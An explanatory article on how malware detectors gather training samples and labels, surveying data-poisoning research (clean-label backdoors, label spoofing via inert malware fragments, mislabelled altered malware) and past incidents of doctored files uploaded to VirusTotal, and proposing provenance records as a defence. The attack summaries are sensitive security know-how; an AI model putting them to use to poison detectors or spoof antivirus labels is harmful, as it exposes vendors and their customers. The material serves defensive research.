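# Tracking where malware training samples come from and weighting them by trust in the source

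## How malware detectors get their training samples and labels

Malware is software written to harm the people or organisations whose machines run it, and antivirus products try to recognise it before it runs. Many of them rely on signatures, which are hashes or byte patterns taken from known malicious files. Signatures are fast but only match what somebody has already seen, so most vendors also train a classifier, a statistical model that uses measurements of a file to score how likely it is to be malicious. The classifier learns from a very large collection of files, each labelled malicious or benign. Practitioners call the benign files goodware.

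There is too much new malware to label those examples by hand. AV-TEST, an institute that tests antivirus products, registers over 450,000 new malicious and potentially unwanted programs every day, according to its *Malware* page. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives an average of 500,000 malicious files a day for 2025, up 7% on the year before. The two companies count different things, but their figures are of the same order of magnitude. Even at five minutes per file, AV-TEST's daily intake would occupy about 4,700 analysts working eight-hour days. A vendor therefore trains mostly on files that none of its staff has looked at, with labels produced by other software, and a good share of those files come from people the vendor doesn't know.

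### Where the files come from

A file's source is the channel through which a vendor received it. Most files that a vendor does not fetch itself come from four kinds of source.

Telemetry is the data a security product sends back from customers' machines. Microsoft Defender Antivirus, for example, first sends metadata about a file it cannot classify to a cloud service, which can request the file itself if the metadata is inconclusive.

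Public uploads come from anyone who wants a file checked, often through an aggregator. An aggregator scans each file with many antivirus engines and passes the files and verdicts to subscribers. The best known is VirusTotal. According to its *How it works*, it runs over 70 scanners, accepts files from any user by web page, browser extension or script, and may share them with premium customers.

Partner feeds are streams of files that other companies supply under a sharing agreement or a paid subscription. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes a public research set of nearly 20 million files that two such companies, Sophos and ReversingLabs, released together.

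A honeypot is a decoy machine that a vendor exposes to the internet so that attackers break in and leave their tools behind. Nobody has a legitimate reason to put a file there, so a honeypot yields malware and almost no goodware.

Vendors also acquire software themselves, mainly to have goodware they can vouch for. According to *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), the usual practice is to take Android apps from the Google Play store, which vets its apps, and Windows programs from fresh installations of packages on Chocolatey, a community-maintained repository with its own review process. The benign files in the collection used in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) came from standard installations of the operating system.

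### From upload to trained model

Suppose someone uploads a Windows program to VirusTotal. Several dozen engines scan it, and the service reports how many detected it as malware, say 34 out of 72, but gives no overall verdict. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a data set of 1.34 million Android apps, points out that whoever takes the file has to turn this count into a label, commonly by treating the file as malware if at least a certain number of engines detect it.

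In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) fully describe how they collected and labeled a benchmark of 3.2 million files. They retrieved VirusTotal's report on each file within 24 hours of its first submission, then queried the file again at least 90 days after that submission. If a file looked benign, they made sure that the engines had scanned it again at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labeled a file benign if it had no detections after that wait, and malicious if five or more products with no known ties to each other detected it. They discarded all other files. They also removed near-duplicates within each week's collection, so that trivial variants of one program would not count as separate examples.

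The wait matters because new malware often goes unrecognised at first. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no engine detected at first but that later crossed the threshold for malware. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) found that 0.3% of new files in a year of VirusTotal's file feed had no detections when first seen but later had several. The feed carried about a million new files a day, so this happened to about 3,000 of each day's files. A vendor that labelled files on the first day and treated those with no detections as benign would put them all into its goodware.

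The condition about ties between products is there because their verdicts may not be independent. Some vendors license another company's engine, some have the same owner, and VirusTotal shares results among the participating companies, which use them to improve their own systems. Ten detections may therefore be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

Researchers disagree on where to set the threshold. *MH-1M* recommends four detections for Android apps, and Joyce and colleagues required five. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that every malicious file in the original EMBER data set, an earlier benchmark of Windows programs, had at least 40. The Monday upload, with 34 detections, is malware by the first two rules but not by the third. *Maat* (2020), a study of labelling from VirusTotal scans, calls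 these thresholds ad hoc and adds that a good threshold can become unreliable because VirusTotal changes the set of scanners it runs. A vendor can improve on the count with its own analysis, but for most outside files the count is a large part of its evidence.

The next step is feature extraction, in which a program reads the file, usually without running it, and turns it into a fixed-length list of numbers. These include the file's size, fields from its headers, counts of informative strings, and facts about its digital signature. The current EMBER format produces 2,568 such numbers per file. A learning algorithm then fits a model to the numbers and labels. The model is often an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. None of the 2,568 numbers records who gave the file to the vendor, so by default the algorithm gives an anonymous upload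 the same weight as a program that the vendor's own staff installed from the original disc.

Before release, the vendor tests the model on files newer than those it trained on, because the model will have to classify newer files in use. Harang and Rudd recommend splitting the data by first-seen time, the earliest time a named observer (in their case, ReversingLabs' telemetry) recorded the file. Their recommended split uses files up to late November 2018 for training, the next six weeks for validation, and the rest for testing. The vendor also picks the score above which the product raises an alarm. This threshold has to limit false alarms to at most one in a thousand goodware files, because customers run far more goodware than malware.

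Malware keeps changing after a model ships, so detection rates fall on files newer than the training period, and the vendor retrains. Dolejš and colleagues describe the result as a continuous pipeline in which collection, feature extraction and retraining all run automatically. This gives an attacker repeated chances to get a file into the training data, and a planted file that stays in the archive can be used to train every later model too.

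### Why vendors buy files from outside

Even a company with tens of millions of customers may not have enough files of its own to train a malware detector. Severi and colleagues, two of whom did the work while at the security company FireEye, put the need at tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and Harang and Rudd give the same range for commercial models.

Telemetry seems large enough to supply training samples, but few of the files it covers are detected as malicious, and the vendor may not hold the files themselves. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's feed with a large security vendor's telemetry over one month at the end of 2021. The telemetry covered 686.5 million distinct files, 17 times as many as the feed. But the vendor's engine raised alerts on only 1.9 million malicious files, while the feed held 14.8 million files with at least four detections. The telemetry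 in the study also consisted only of metadata, and a vendor cannot extract features from a file it does not hold, even if it can look up the file's hash.

Goodware is even harder to collect, and Severi and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty. Benign software includes programs that one firm wrote for its own use, dozens of versions of every popular application, and the same code built with different compilers. Earlier research cited by van Liebergen and colleagues found that 94% of the files in antivirus telemetry appear on a single device. A vendor could install every package in every public catalogue and still lack a company's in-house payroll tool, which the vendor's detector must not flag. Customers may also be unwilling to share such files. By default, Microsoft's product asks the user before it submits a file likely to contain personal information.

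So vendors take varied goodware where they can get it, and much of it comes from channels open to anyone.

### What an attacker can do with this

Poisoning means planting samples in training data so that the trained detector makes errors the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to break into the vendor's systems, because the vendor collects the files itself. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts these attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse in general, a targeted attack makes it misjudge a particular file, and a backdoor attack makes it misjudge any file that contains a chosen pattern.

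The simplest case is malware that enters the training set labeled as benign. Dolejš and colleagues simulated this by adding altered malicious programs with benign labels, and the trained model missed other malware as well.

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker plants correctly labelled files that carry a pattern, so that malware with the same pattern later passes as benign. In one experiment by Severi and colleagues, the training set held 600,000 files, and the attacker contributed 6,000 correctly labelled benign files that all had the same values in eight features. The model learned to treat the eight values together as a strong sign of goodware, and malware altered to have the same values then passed as benign. The researchers chose this design because they assumed that no attacker could control the verdicts of dozens of independent engines.

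Lan and colleagues showed that this assumption is only partly true. In label spoofing, an attacker alters a file so that antivirus engines give it the wrong label, which then enters training data. For example, an attacker can add to a harmless Android game a small inert fragment that engines recognise from real malware. The game remains harmless, but enough engines flag it to exceed any ordinary threshold, so vendors who rely on the count label it malware. With enough such files in the training set, the detector starts to raise false alarms on harmless apps, or on one particular company's app if the attacker chooses to target it.

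The poisoning ratio measures the size of an attack as the share of the training set that the attacker planted. With 6,000 planted files in a training set of 600,000, the ratio is 1%. Half of that training set was goodware, and the planted files were all in that half, so they made up about 2% of the benign class. The attack success rate measures the effect as the share of the attacker's chosen files that the poisoned detector misclassifies as intended. If the clean detector caught all of 1,000 malicious files and the poisoned one misses 970 of them once they carry the pattern, the rate is 97%, roughly what the strongest version of the eight-feature attack achieved.

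A ratio of planted files from a research data set is hard to convert into a number of files at a vendor's scale. One per cent of 100 million files is a million, which is a lot to plant unnoticed. But Severi and colleagues attribute the effect to how densely the planted files fill their region of the feature space compared with the genuine files around them. If they are right, an attacker who picks a sparse region may need far fewer files than the overall ratio implies.

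### Why the route of arrival is worth recording

A careful attacker prepares for defenders to inspect the files. One variant of the backdoor in Severi and colleagues' work uses only combinations of values that hundreds or thousands of genuine goodware files already share. For general label spoofing, Lan and colleagues altered files without changing the output of three well-known feature extractors. Ordinary testing may not help much either, because the eight-feature attack changed accuracy on clean files by less than 0.1% on average.

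Even when a poisoned file looks ordinary, the way it arrived can be suspicious. The attacker controls everything about the file's content but only some things about its arrival, because other parties keep part of that record. VirusTotal, for instance, stores the dates and countries of origin of each file's submissions and shows them to its enterprise customers. Such records can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single file. For example, six thousand seemingly unrelated utilities might all have reached the vendor by anonymous upload in the same fortnight, with no trace of any of them on a customer's machine.

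A vendor using provenance controls records where, when and through whom each sample and its label arrived, and uses this record to decide how much the sample may influence the model. Cinà and colleagues trace the underlying ideas to the design principles for secure computer systems that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. They name access control, which limits who may change the training data, and audit trails, which show afterwards who supplied what. Provenance is evidence about the supplier, though, and only indirectly about the file. Most people who upload a program anonymously just want to know whether it is safe, and a patient attacker can spread files over many accounts and months. Still, if a vendor learns a year later that one of its feeds was corrupt, it can remove that feed's files and retrain, provided it recorded the source when the files came in.

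## Attacks that arrived through public uploads and shared samples

The best-documented attack through these channels hit Microsoft in March 2013. It targeted the automated system that wrote signatures for Microsoft's antivirus product, not a trained classifier. Like a malware training pipeline, that system automatically processed files from upload sites and partner feeds.

### Microsoft's false alarms of March 2013

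On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began reporting three harmless programs as malware: a Brother printer installer, an Epson portal service and a small file utility (Jia and Batchelder, 2013, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*). The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected the detections and released fixes within eight hours. It then looked for the cause. The day before, somebody had fed its systems hundreds of clean files with fragments of detection patterns added to them, some from Microsoft's own signatures and some from other vendors'.

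The two Microsoft researchers gave the details that October at Virus Bulletin, an antivirus industry conference, in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013). The first wave lasted from 6 March to 12 April and consisted of about 300 altered clean files. The sender uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. None of the files had been seen in real use, but many vendors wrote signatures for them and passed the files on to other vendors. Microsoft's automation mistook the altered files for disguised malware and wrote a signature broad enough to catch similar files. Most of each file was still ordinary software, so the signature also matched the genuine programs.

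A second wave began on 29 April and was still going on in October. The sender uploaded about 2,000 junk files, and Batchelder and Jia assumed the aim was to find weaknesses in the signatures themselves, such as unrelated files that share the same short checksum. One such weakness almost caused another false alarm. Some vendors passed the junk on to outside testers, and two of the files appeared in the set that AV-TEST used in August. Andreas Marx of AV-TEST traced how they got there. Vendors give files to aggregators, which share them with testers and other vendors. The testers check the files but ultimately trust the vendors that supplied them. A product that ignores a junk file in a test set looks worse than one that flags it, so vendors have a reason to write a useless detection.

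Batchelder and Jia interpreted both waves as reconnaissance. If they were right, the printer false alarms may have been a by-product of probing. They described a later stage, still to come, in which the attacker would make one chosen company's software look malicious. They searched the previous three months for signs that this had already happened and found six suspicious events, none conclusive. They also looked for false telemetry from the roughly 1 in 100,000 machines that reported through Tor and found none.

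Microsoft then began to detect altered clean files automatically, limited their signatures to the narrower, static kind, and required a match on a full SHA-1 hash where a short checksum had been enough. It also monitored telemetry for anomalies and helped set up a working group with other vendors. Two more changes concerned provenance. Microsoft added "attestation of sourcing", a statement of where the sample came from, to its requirements for sharing samples, and its automation stopped giving a file "credit" for other vendors' detections.

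Suppose somebody uploads a crafted file to VirusTotal, and three vendors collect it, write a detection and include the file in the feeds they send to Microsoft. Microsoft now has the file from four suppliers, with three detections, all traceable to one anonymous upload. Attestation reveals the common origin, and the rule on credit keeps the three detections from counting as evidence, so the two belong together. But an attestation is only the partner's word, and a partner that never recorded where it got the file can't give a useful one.

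Other vendors had similar trouble. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) describes how his company, Kaspersky Lab, wrongly flagged the Steam gaming client, Mail.ru's game centre and the QQ messaging client in November 2012. Over several months, the company's researchers had received several dozen altered copies of these programs through VirusTotal and similar exchanges and had stored them as malware. The false alarms started only when the real developers released new versions, which neither Kaspersky Lab nor the attacker controlled. The system compared each new version with its malware database, found very similar files and flagged it.

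In April 2015, Reuters spoke to two more victims, Avast and AVG. Avast employees had found a wide range of doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, described waves of bad samples about four times a year for some four years, the last in early 2013. He said they stopped after AVG set up special filters and improved its detection engine, though the attacker may have given up at about the same time anyway.

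### How one vendor's verdict spreads to others

Microsoft's rule on credit addressed a habit the industry had argued about for years. In early 2010 Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment in which it made 20 harmless programs, wrote false detections for ten of them and uploaded them to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other vendors were detecting files that only Kaspersky had any reason to flag. ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several of those vendors detected only one or two of the files.

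An accident from the same year is better evidence, because its dates and names are recorded. In March 2010 the Spanish vendor Panda Security published a harmless program that let customers check their connection to its cloud service. Panda had set its own servers to flag the program, and Symantec's product marked it as suspicious because it was rare. On 20 March Kaspersky's engine began to detect it as Bredolab, an unrelated malware family. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* reports that about twenty more engines were detecting the file by mid-May. More than half of them also called it Bredolab, which would be very unlikely if their mistakes were independent.

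Copied detections can also change a label based on a detection count. Six days after Kaspersky's signature appeared, the file had six detections, enough to label it malware under a threshold of four or five. Waiting would not have helped, since new detections were still arriving two months after publication. Discounting engines with known business ties would not be enough either, because a vendor can copy a verdict from VirusTotal without an agreement with the company that issued it. Kaspersky removed its signature by early June.

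Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian vendor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test. His company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and a week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged them.

Vendors had a commercial reason to follow each other's detections. Testers could verify only some of their samples by hand, and classified the rest by the reputation of the source and the verdicts of several scanners. A product that didn't flag a file its rivals flagged therefore looked bad, even when the file was clean (Threatpost, 2010). In a joint note, Kaspersky Lab's *Cascading false positives*, researchers from Kaspersky and ESET agreed that this was a problem for the whole industry, and added that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed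 using the service to validate samples.

All these cases are more than a decade old. By 2015, according to Reuters, security companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on eliminating false alarms, so copying may be rarer now.

### The allegations against Kaspersky Lab

On 14 August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of secretly trying to make rivals' products flag clean files. They said staff doctored copies of common software and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. According to them, the attacks went on intermittently for more than ten years, peaked between 2009 and 2013, and had targets including Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish companies he believed were copying his product.

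Two weeks later, Reuters published a second story quoting 2009 emails in which Kaspersky appeared to urge an attack of this kind on AVG and to describe an earlier one in China as a success. Reuters said the emails did not confirm that anyone had attacked AVG. In its first story, it had said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident at Microsoft.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever conducting a secret campaign to make competitors produce false positives, and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said its 2010 experiment was a single test with 20 clean and useless files, which it had made public and shared with journalists. It added that it had been a victim itself in 2012, and that leading vendors had met privately during the 2013 Virus Bulletin conference to work out who was responsible, without success. Eugene Kaspersky called the first story a mixture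 of facts and "pure fiction". Kaspersky Lab (2015) also said the emails "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda. Sharov, who runs a competing firm, told KrebsOnSecurity that he was not convinced Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

The public evidence doesn't settle who was responsible. Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to try to find out, because the weakness lay in systems "based on trust". The former employees and the company do agree that doctored copies of well-known programs reached vendors through VirusTotal from a sender nobody could identify.

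### Planted files with correct labels

These incidents corrupted signatures. A burst of mutated ransomware on an upload site was closer to an attack on training data (see the section on first-seen times), but most evidence on poisoned classifiers comes from experiments.

The clean-label backdoor from Severi and colleagues does not require anyone to mislabel a file. The success rate of about 97% mentioned earlier assumed an attacker who could set any feature at will. The researchers also tested a more realistic attacker, limited to the 17 features that their tool could change in real Windows programs. With the same 6,000 planted files, 1% of the training set, the decision-tree model missed 41% to 44% of the malware that carried the pattern. With the stealthier variant, which uses only combinations of values common in genuine goodware, the model missed 17%.

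The researchers altered a sample of benign programs and ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment for observing what a program does. Every file that carried the pattern kept its benign label. Two commercial antivirus engines also kept their verdicts on the altered programs.

Severi and colleagues then tested three filters meant to detect planted files by their content. One searches for unusually tight clusters of files. Another, called spectral signatures, scores each file by its position along the direction in which the data vary most and drops the 15% with the highest scores. The third, an isolation forest, searches for files that are easy to separate from the rest. The table gives the results for the decision-tree model, whose training set included about 300,000 benign files.

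| Filter | Planted files removed, stronger attack | Goodware removed, stronger attack | Planted files removed, stealthy attack | Goodware removed, stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest removed every file planted in the stronger attack, along with about 4% of the goodware, and the retrained model again recognised 99% of the marked malware. Against the stealthy attack, it removed 3.4% of the planted files and about 3% of the goodware, barely better than deleting files at random. The other two filters did worse than random deletion. Clustering, for instance, removed 27% of the planted files and 38% of the genuine ones.

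Even the good result depended on assuming that the defender knew the attacker would choose among the 32 most important features, so the researchers ran the filters on only those. On the full set of features, the isolation forest found about 1% of the planted files. A later section covers the drawbacks of discarding so much goodware.

Attacks are also less effective when the attacker needs to be stealthy or knows less about the vendor's system. All of these attacks require knowledge of the features the vendor uses. The weakest attacker in the study used the stealthy method and the 17 features, with access to a fifth of the training data and a substitute for the vendor's model. This attacker reduced recognition of marked malware by about 11% when controlling 1% of the training set, and by about 40% when controlling 4%.

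### Planted files with wrong labels

A wrong label makes a planted file more damaging. Dolejš and colleagues tested this with altered malware and a reduced set of 12,500 files. The detector's performance stayed stable when the altered malware was correctly labeled in training, but the share of malware detected fell from 94.7% to 86.0% when it was labeled benign and made up 2.85% of the training data. This doesn't contradict the results of Severi and colleagues, who planted goodware and measured detection only of malware carrying the same pattern, whereas Dolejš and colleagues planted malware and measured detection in general.

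The poisoned model also raised fewer false alarms, on 0.9% of goodware instead of 3.2%, and ranked malware above goodware almost exactly as well as before. Much of the loss therefore looks like a shift in the alarm threshold, and a vendor might recover part of it by resetting the threshold on clean data.

Dolejš and colleagues' defence was a committee of three models trained on separate data. One examines a file's byte distribution, one its text and libraries, and one its structure. A file enters training only if all three agree on it. The committee stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered planted malware and kept 84.5% of clean files. However, the most lightly altered malware did the most harm. They say the structure model easily spots the light alterations too, but they give no comparable percentage.

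Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report a much larger effect from a smaller share of mislabelled files. They used automated tools to alter real malware so that it would pass as benign, then labelled some of the altered files benign and added them to a training set. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. One likely reason for the larger effect is that their data are narrower. This part of the collection covers 17 malware families, altered by a handful of tools, so the planted files may closely resemble those used for testing. They have published nearly 78,000 altered files, with scores and VirusTotal results for each. A vendor that gathers samples from public collections could now pick up such files without anyone intending an attack.

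In both studies the researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves, so the results don't show whether an outsider could get real antivirus engines to mislabel files. That depends on whether the attacker wants malware labeled as benign or benign files labeled as malicious.

#### Making harmless software look malicious

Lan and colleagues added a small, inert malicious file to each of 160 harmless Android apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. (The paper's introduction gives an average of 20, but 13 is the figure from this test.) To check that the added file was responsible, they also submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and reassembled without it, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 apps at their request.

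They simulated the rest of the attack to avoid polluting public data further. Spoofing 328 of the roughly 33,000 apps in the training set, or 1%, did only modest general damage. At a threshold allowing one false alarm per thousand harmless apps, detection fell by one to four percentage points in four of the five models and by about 12 in the fifth, a neural network. Each drop was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs.

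An attack on a single app was far more effective. The researchers added five slightly different versions of TikTok, labelled as malware, and tested whether the retrained models would flag the real app. At a threshold of one false alarm per hundred, four of the five models flagged it in every run. At the stricter threshold, which is closer to what customers would accept, the decision-tree model never flagged TikTok after five planted versions, but flagged it in 80% of runs after 100 and in all runs after 500. A linear model never flagged it. Two models that used other features flagged it in 80% and 90% of runs with only five versions.

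Lan and colleagues also tried a defence that compares each file's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. With 100 planted versions, it prevented almost none of the false alarms at the looser threshold. The versions lie close together and all carry the same wrong label, so each one makes the others' labels look correct. The stricter threshold protected several models better, but usually made them miss much more malware.

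Checking an app's origin could help against this attack, because altering an Android app invalidates its developer's digital signature. A vendor that keeps a list of developers' genuine signatures could recognise the real version of a popular app and treat an unsigned or re-signed copy with more suspicion, though only for developers on the list. Lan and colleagues do not assume that antivirus engines learn from VirusTotal, so the victims are the people who train detectors on the engines' verdicts.

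#### Making malware look harmless

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tested both directions on Windows programs. They installed 13 real antivirus engines, used their verdicts to label training data, and trained eight detectors of very different designs on it. The attacker in the study can submit files and see the verdicts but knows nothing about the detectors. Small changes to a file often reverse an engine's verdict, but the input to a detector that analyzes the whole file stays almost the same. Training on the altered copies therefore teaches the detector the wrong label for the original.

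The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 benign programs as targets. For each, they planted between 5 and 100 altered versions, then counted how often the retrained detectors misclassified the originals. The collection held 241,070 files, 70% of which were used for training.

| Planted files per target | Share of training set per target | Share for all 60 targets | Success, labels from Microsoft Defender | Success, labels from 13 engines |
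|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The main result was a 92.08% success rate when the files planted for each target made up 0.06% of the training set. The experiment planted files for all 60 targets at once, so together they made up 3.7%. Yang and colleagues also attacked two programs one at a time, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus. At the highest dose, all eight detectors misclassified both. A total of 0.06% can therefore be enough, but only these two attacks tested that directly.

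Ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points from 97.43%. With labels from the 13 engines, the attack still succeeded 82% to 87% of the time against six published defences, including spectral signatures. Most of these defences look for planted files that stand out, but each file planted in this attack closely resembles an ordinary program.

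The 13 engines stand in for VirusTotal's much larger set, and the researchers also tested 30 altered benign programs and 30 altered malware files on VirusTotal itself. The benign programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, far above any usual threshold for malware. The malware fell from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, but a vendor that requires few or no detections before calling a file benign would still label these files as malware. Yang and colleagues estimate that changes aimed at all the engines would still be tiny, but they have not shown that such changes work. So far, the demonstrated danger for vendors who use VirusTotal's counts is that harmless software gets labelled malicious. Getting malware labelled benign has been shown only where the labels came from a single engine or a small panel.

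### What each attack needs

All of the experiments assume that the vendor collects the planted files. Yang and colleagues state this assumption and note that real pipelines may check provenance, remove duplicates, rescan files after a delay or have analysts review them, but they tested none of these steps. Only Dolejš and colleagues put a filter between the incoming files and the training set. A success rate of 92% therefore applies only once the planted files are in the training set and doesn't measure how many would get in.

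Beyond a channel that accepts files from strangers, the attacks differ in what they require.

| Source | Wrong label needed | Many variants of one file needed | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batchelder and Jia | Yes | No | How vendors' automation reacts to a file |
| Severi and colleagues | No | No | The detector's features, and some typical training data |
| Lan and colleagues, attack on one app | Yes | Yes | Which files engines flag, and what the detector ignores |
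| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The engines' verdicts on submitted files |
| Dolejš and colleagues | Yes | No | Roughly which features the detector uses |

An attacker who needs a wrong label depends on other people making mistakes and not correcting them. A vendor can make the attack harder by following Yang and colleagues' recommendation to treat engine verdicts as only one signal, and to check further when the engines disagree, when the number of detections is near the threshold or when a label changes abruptly. The spoofed benign programs in their test had almost 26 detections each, so they would not trigger the check for borderline counts.

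The attack's need for many variants is a weakness because the variants resemble each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that vendors find groups of similar files and limit how many they train on or how much weight those files get. Judging roughly from their dose table, keeping only 10 of every 100 variants would reduce the attack's success with the 13-engine labels from about 92% to 70%, and keeping only 5 would still leave it at 56%.

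As with the backdoor, the number of planted files the attack needs may not grow in proportion to the training set. For a vendor with 100 million files, 0.06% would be 60,000 variants of a single program, but a few hundred might be enough if the effect depends mainly on how many planted files surround the target.

An attacker planting a clean-label backdoor mostly needs patience. The planted files are labeled correctly, so no later scan will change their labels, and the files can be different programs. The attacker can spread the uploads over months, as long as the vendor keeps old samples and continues to use the same features.

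## What to record about each sample

Planted files may have nothing in common except how they arrived, and a vendor can find that connection only if it recorded the details at the time. A sample's provenance record stores where, when, how and through whom the sample and its label arrived. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested their method on simulated networks of connected devices and gave the device, its firmware version, the user and the time as examples of provenance data. Malware samples need more fields because people repackage files, companies pass them on, and most labels come from somebody else.

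### Fields and the decisions they serve

One file can arrive many times and collect dozens of labels. If the vendor keeps a single row per file, each new arrival either overwrites the last one or goes unrecorded. A better design keeps one entry for each file, one for each sighting (a single arrival of the file through any channel), and one for each label. The middle column below names the party the vendor relies on for each field.

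| Field | Who vouches for it | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file as received | The vendor | Merging repeat arrivals, and finding the file again |
| Channel | The vendor | How much weight the sample gets in training |
| Submitter or device identifier | The vendor for its own customers, otherwise the aggregator or partner | Limiting what one submitter can contribute, and removing all of it if necessary |
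| Time received | The vendor's own clock | Which training period the file belongs to, and how long to hold it back |
| How the file was obtained | Whoever collected it | Whether to treat the file as software in real use |
| Every hand it passed through | Each company, for its own step | How many independent origins the file has |
| Parent archive or installer | Whoever unpacked it | Whether to count several files as one delivery |
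| Each label, with its giver and date | The giver | When to relabel, and which verdicts to discount as copies |
| Near-duplicate cluster | The vendor's own calculation | How many variants of one program to train on |
| Model versions trained on it | The vendor's training system | Which models to replace after an attack |

The hash should cover the exact bytes that arrived. If the vendor later changes the file, the record needs both hashes and a note of the change. For SOREL-20M, Harang and Rudd disabled the malware they released by setting two header fields to zero, but they indexed each program under the hash of the original. Anyone who hashes a released file therefore gets a value that is not in the index.

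The channel and the way a file was obtained are easy to confuse. A partner feed is a channel, but the partner may have found the file on a customer's machine, in a honeypot or on VirusTotal, and these are very different kinds of evidence. To record the submitter, a vendor can store a code derived from the account or device with a secret key, which protects the customer's identity but still shows when two files came from the same machine.

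The parent matters because one delivery can produce many samples, as when a vendor unpacks 40 libraries from a single installer. If the installer turns out to be malicious, the vendor can use the parent record to find all 40 and check them, since some may be ordinary libraries that the attacker bundled with the malware.

For labels, the vendor should store each engine's verdict, not just the total. According to VirusTotal's *Information about files*, the report on a file lists every engine's result, along with the engine's version and update date. These details can show a vendor that an engine adopted another engine's unusual name for a file a few days later, as happened with Panda's harmless test program. But the report includes only the latest results, so the vendor has to save its own copy on the day it assigns the label. The vendor should also record the engine that made the judgment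 as the label's giver, even when the label arrived in another party's data set. Yang and colleagues trace how a verdict on a stranger's upload can pass from an engine to an aggregator, then to a data set, and then to a detector whose developers never dealt with the engine.

An ordinary hash can't identify variants, because changing one byte gives a completely different value. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce and colleagues used TLSH, a hash that stays similar when files are similar, and treated two files as near-duplicates if their TLSH distance was 30 or less. They cite an evaluation in which this threshold had a false positive rate of 0.00181%. If that rate applies to every pair of unrelated files, a new file compared with an archive of 100 million would match about 1,800 of them by chance. A vendor should therefore store the TLSH value and the clustering rule so that it can regroup the files later,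 and should confirm large clusters by a second method.

For the last field, it is simpler for the vendor to keep a manifest for each model than to list models next to every file. Each manifest lists the hash, label and weight of every file in the model's training set, so the vendor can find the models trained on a file by searching the manifests for its hash. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for 100 million files take up 3.2 gigabytes.

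### Counting independent origins

Suppose someone uploads a disk-cleaning utility to an aggregator at 08:52 on 2 March. The vendor subscribes to the aggregator and collects the file that morning. Over the next four days, four partners also send the file to the vendor.

| Sighting | Received from | Where the supplier got it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aggregator | Anonymous upload | Upload of 2 March, 08:52 |
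| 2 | Partner A | Aggregator | Upload of 2 March, 08:52 |
| 3 | Partner B | Aggregator | Upload of 2 March, 08:52 |
| 4 | Partner C | Partner A | Upload of 2 March, 08:52 |
| 5 | Partner D | Aggregator | Upload of 2 March, 08:52 |

The vendor has five sightings from five organisations, but only one person supplied the file. The vendor finds the origins by tracing each sighting back, one company at a time, to the event that brought the file into the sharing network, such as an upload, a honeypot capture, a report from a customer's machine or a download from the developer's site. It then counts the different events. Partner C's copy takes two steps to trace and ends at the same upload as the others. If a customer's machine later reported the utility too, that would be a second origin, unless the customer was also the uploader.

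Labels need the same treatment, since verdicts that the partners copied from the aggregator's engines are not extra evidence.

Sometimes a partner will not say where a file came from. If Partner D refused, the vendor would have four sightings traced to one upload and a fifth it couldn't trace. With K traced origins and U untraced sightings, the true number of origins lies between K (or 1, if K is zero) and K + U, provided the other suppliers told the truth. The range here is one to two, and it would be one to five if all four partners refused. Whenever a higher count would earn the file more trust, the vendor should use the low end of the range.

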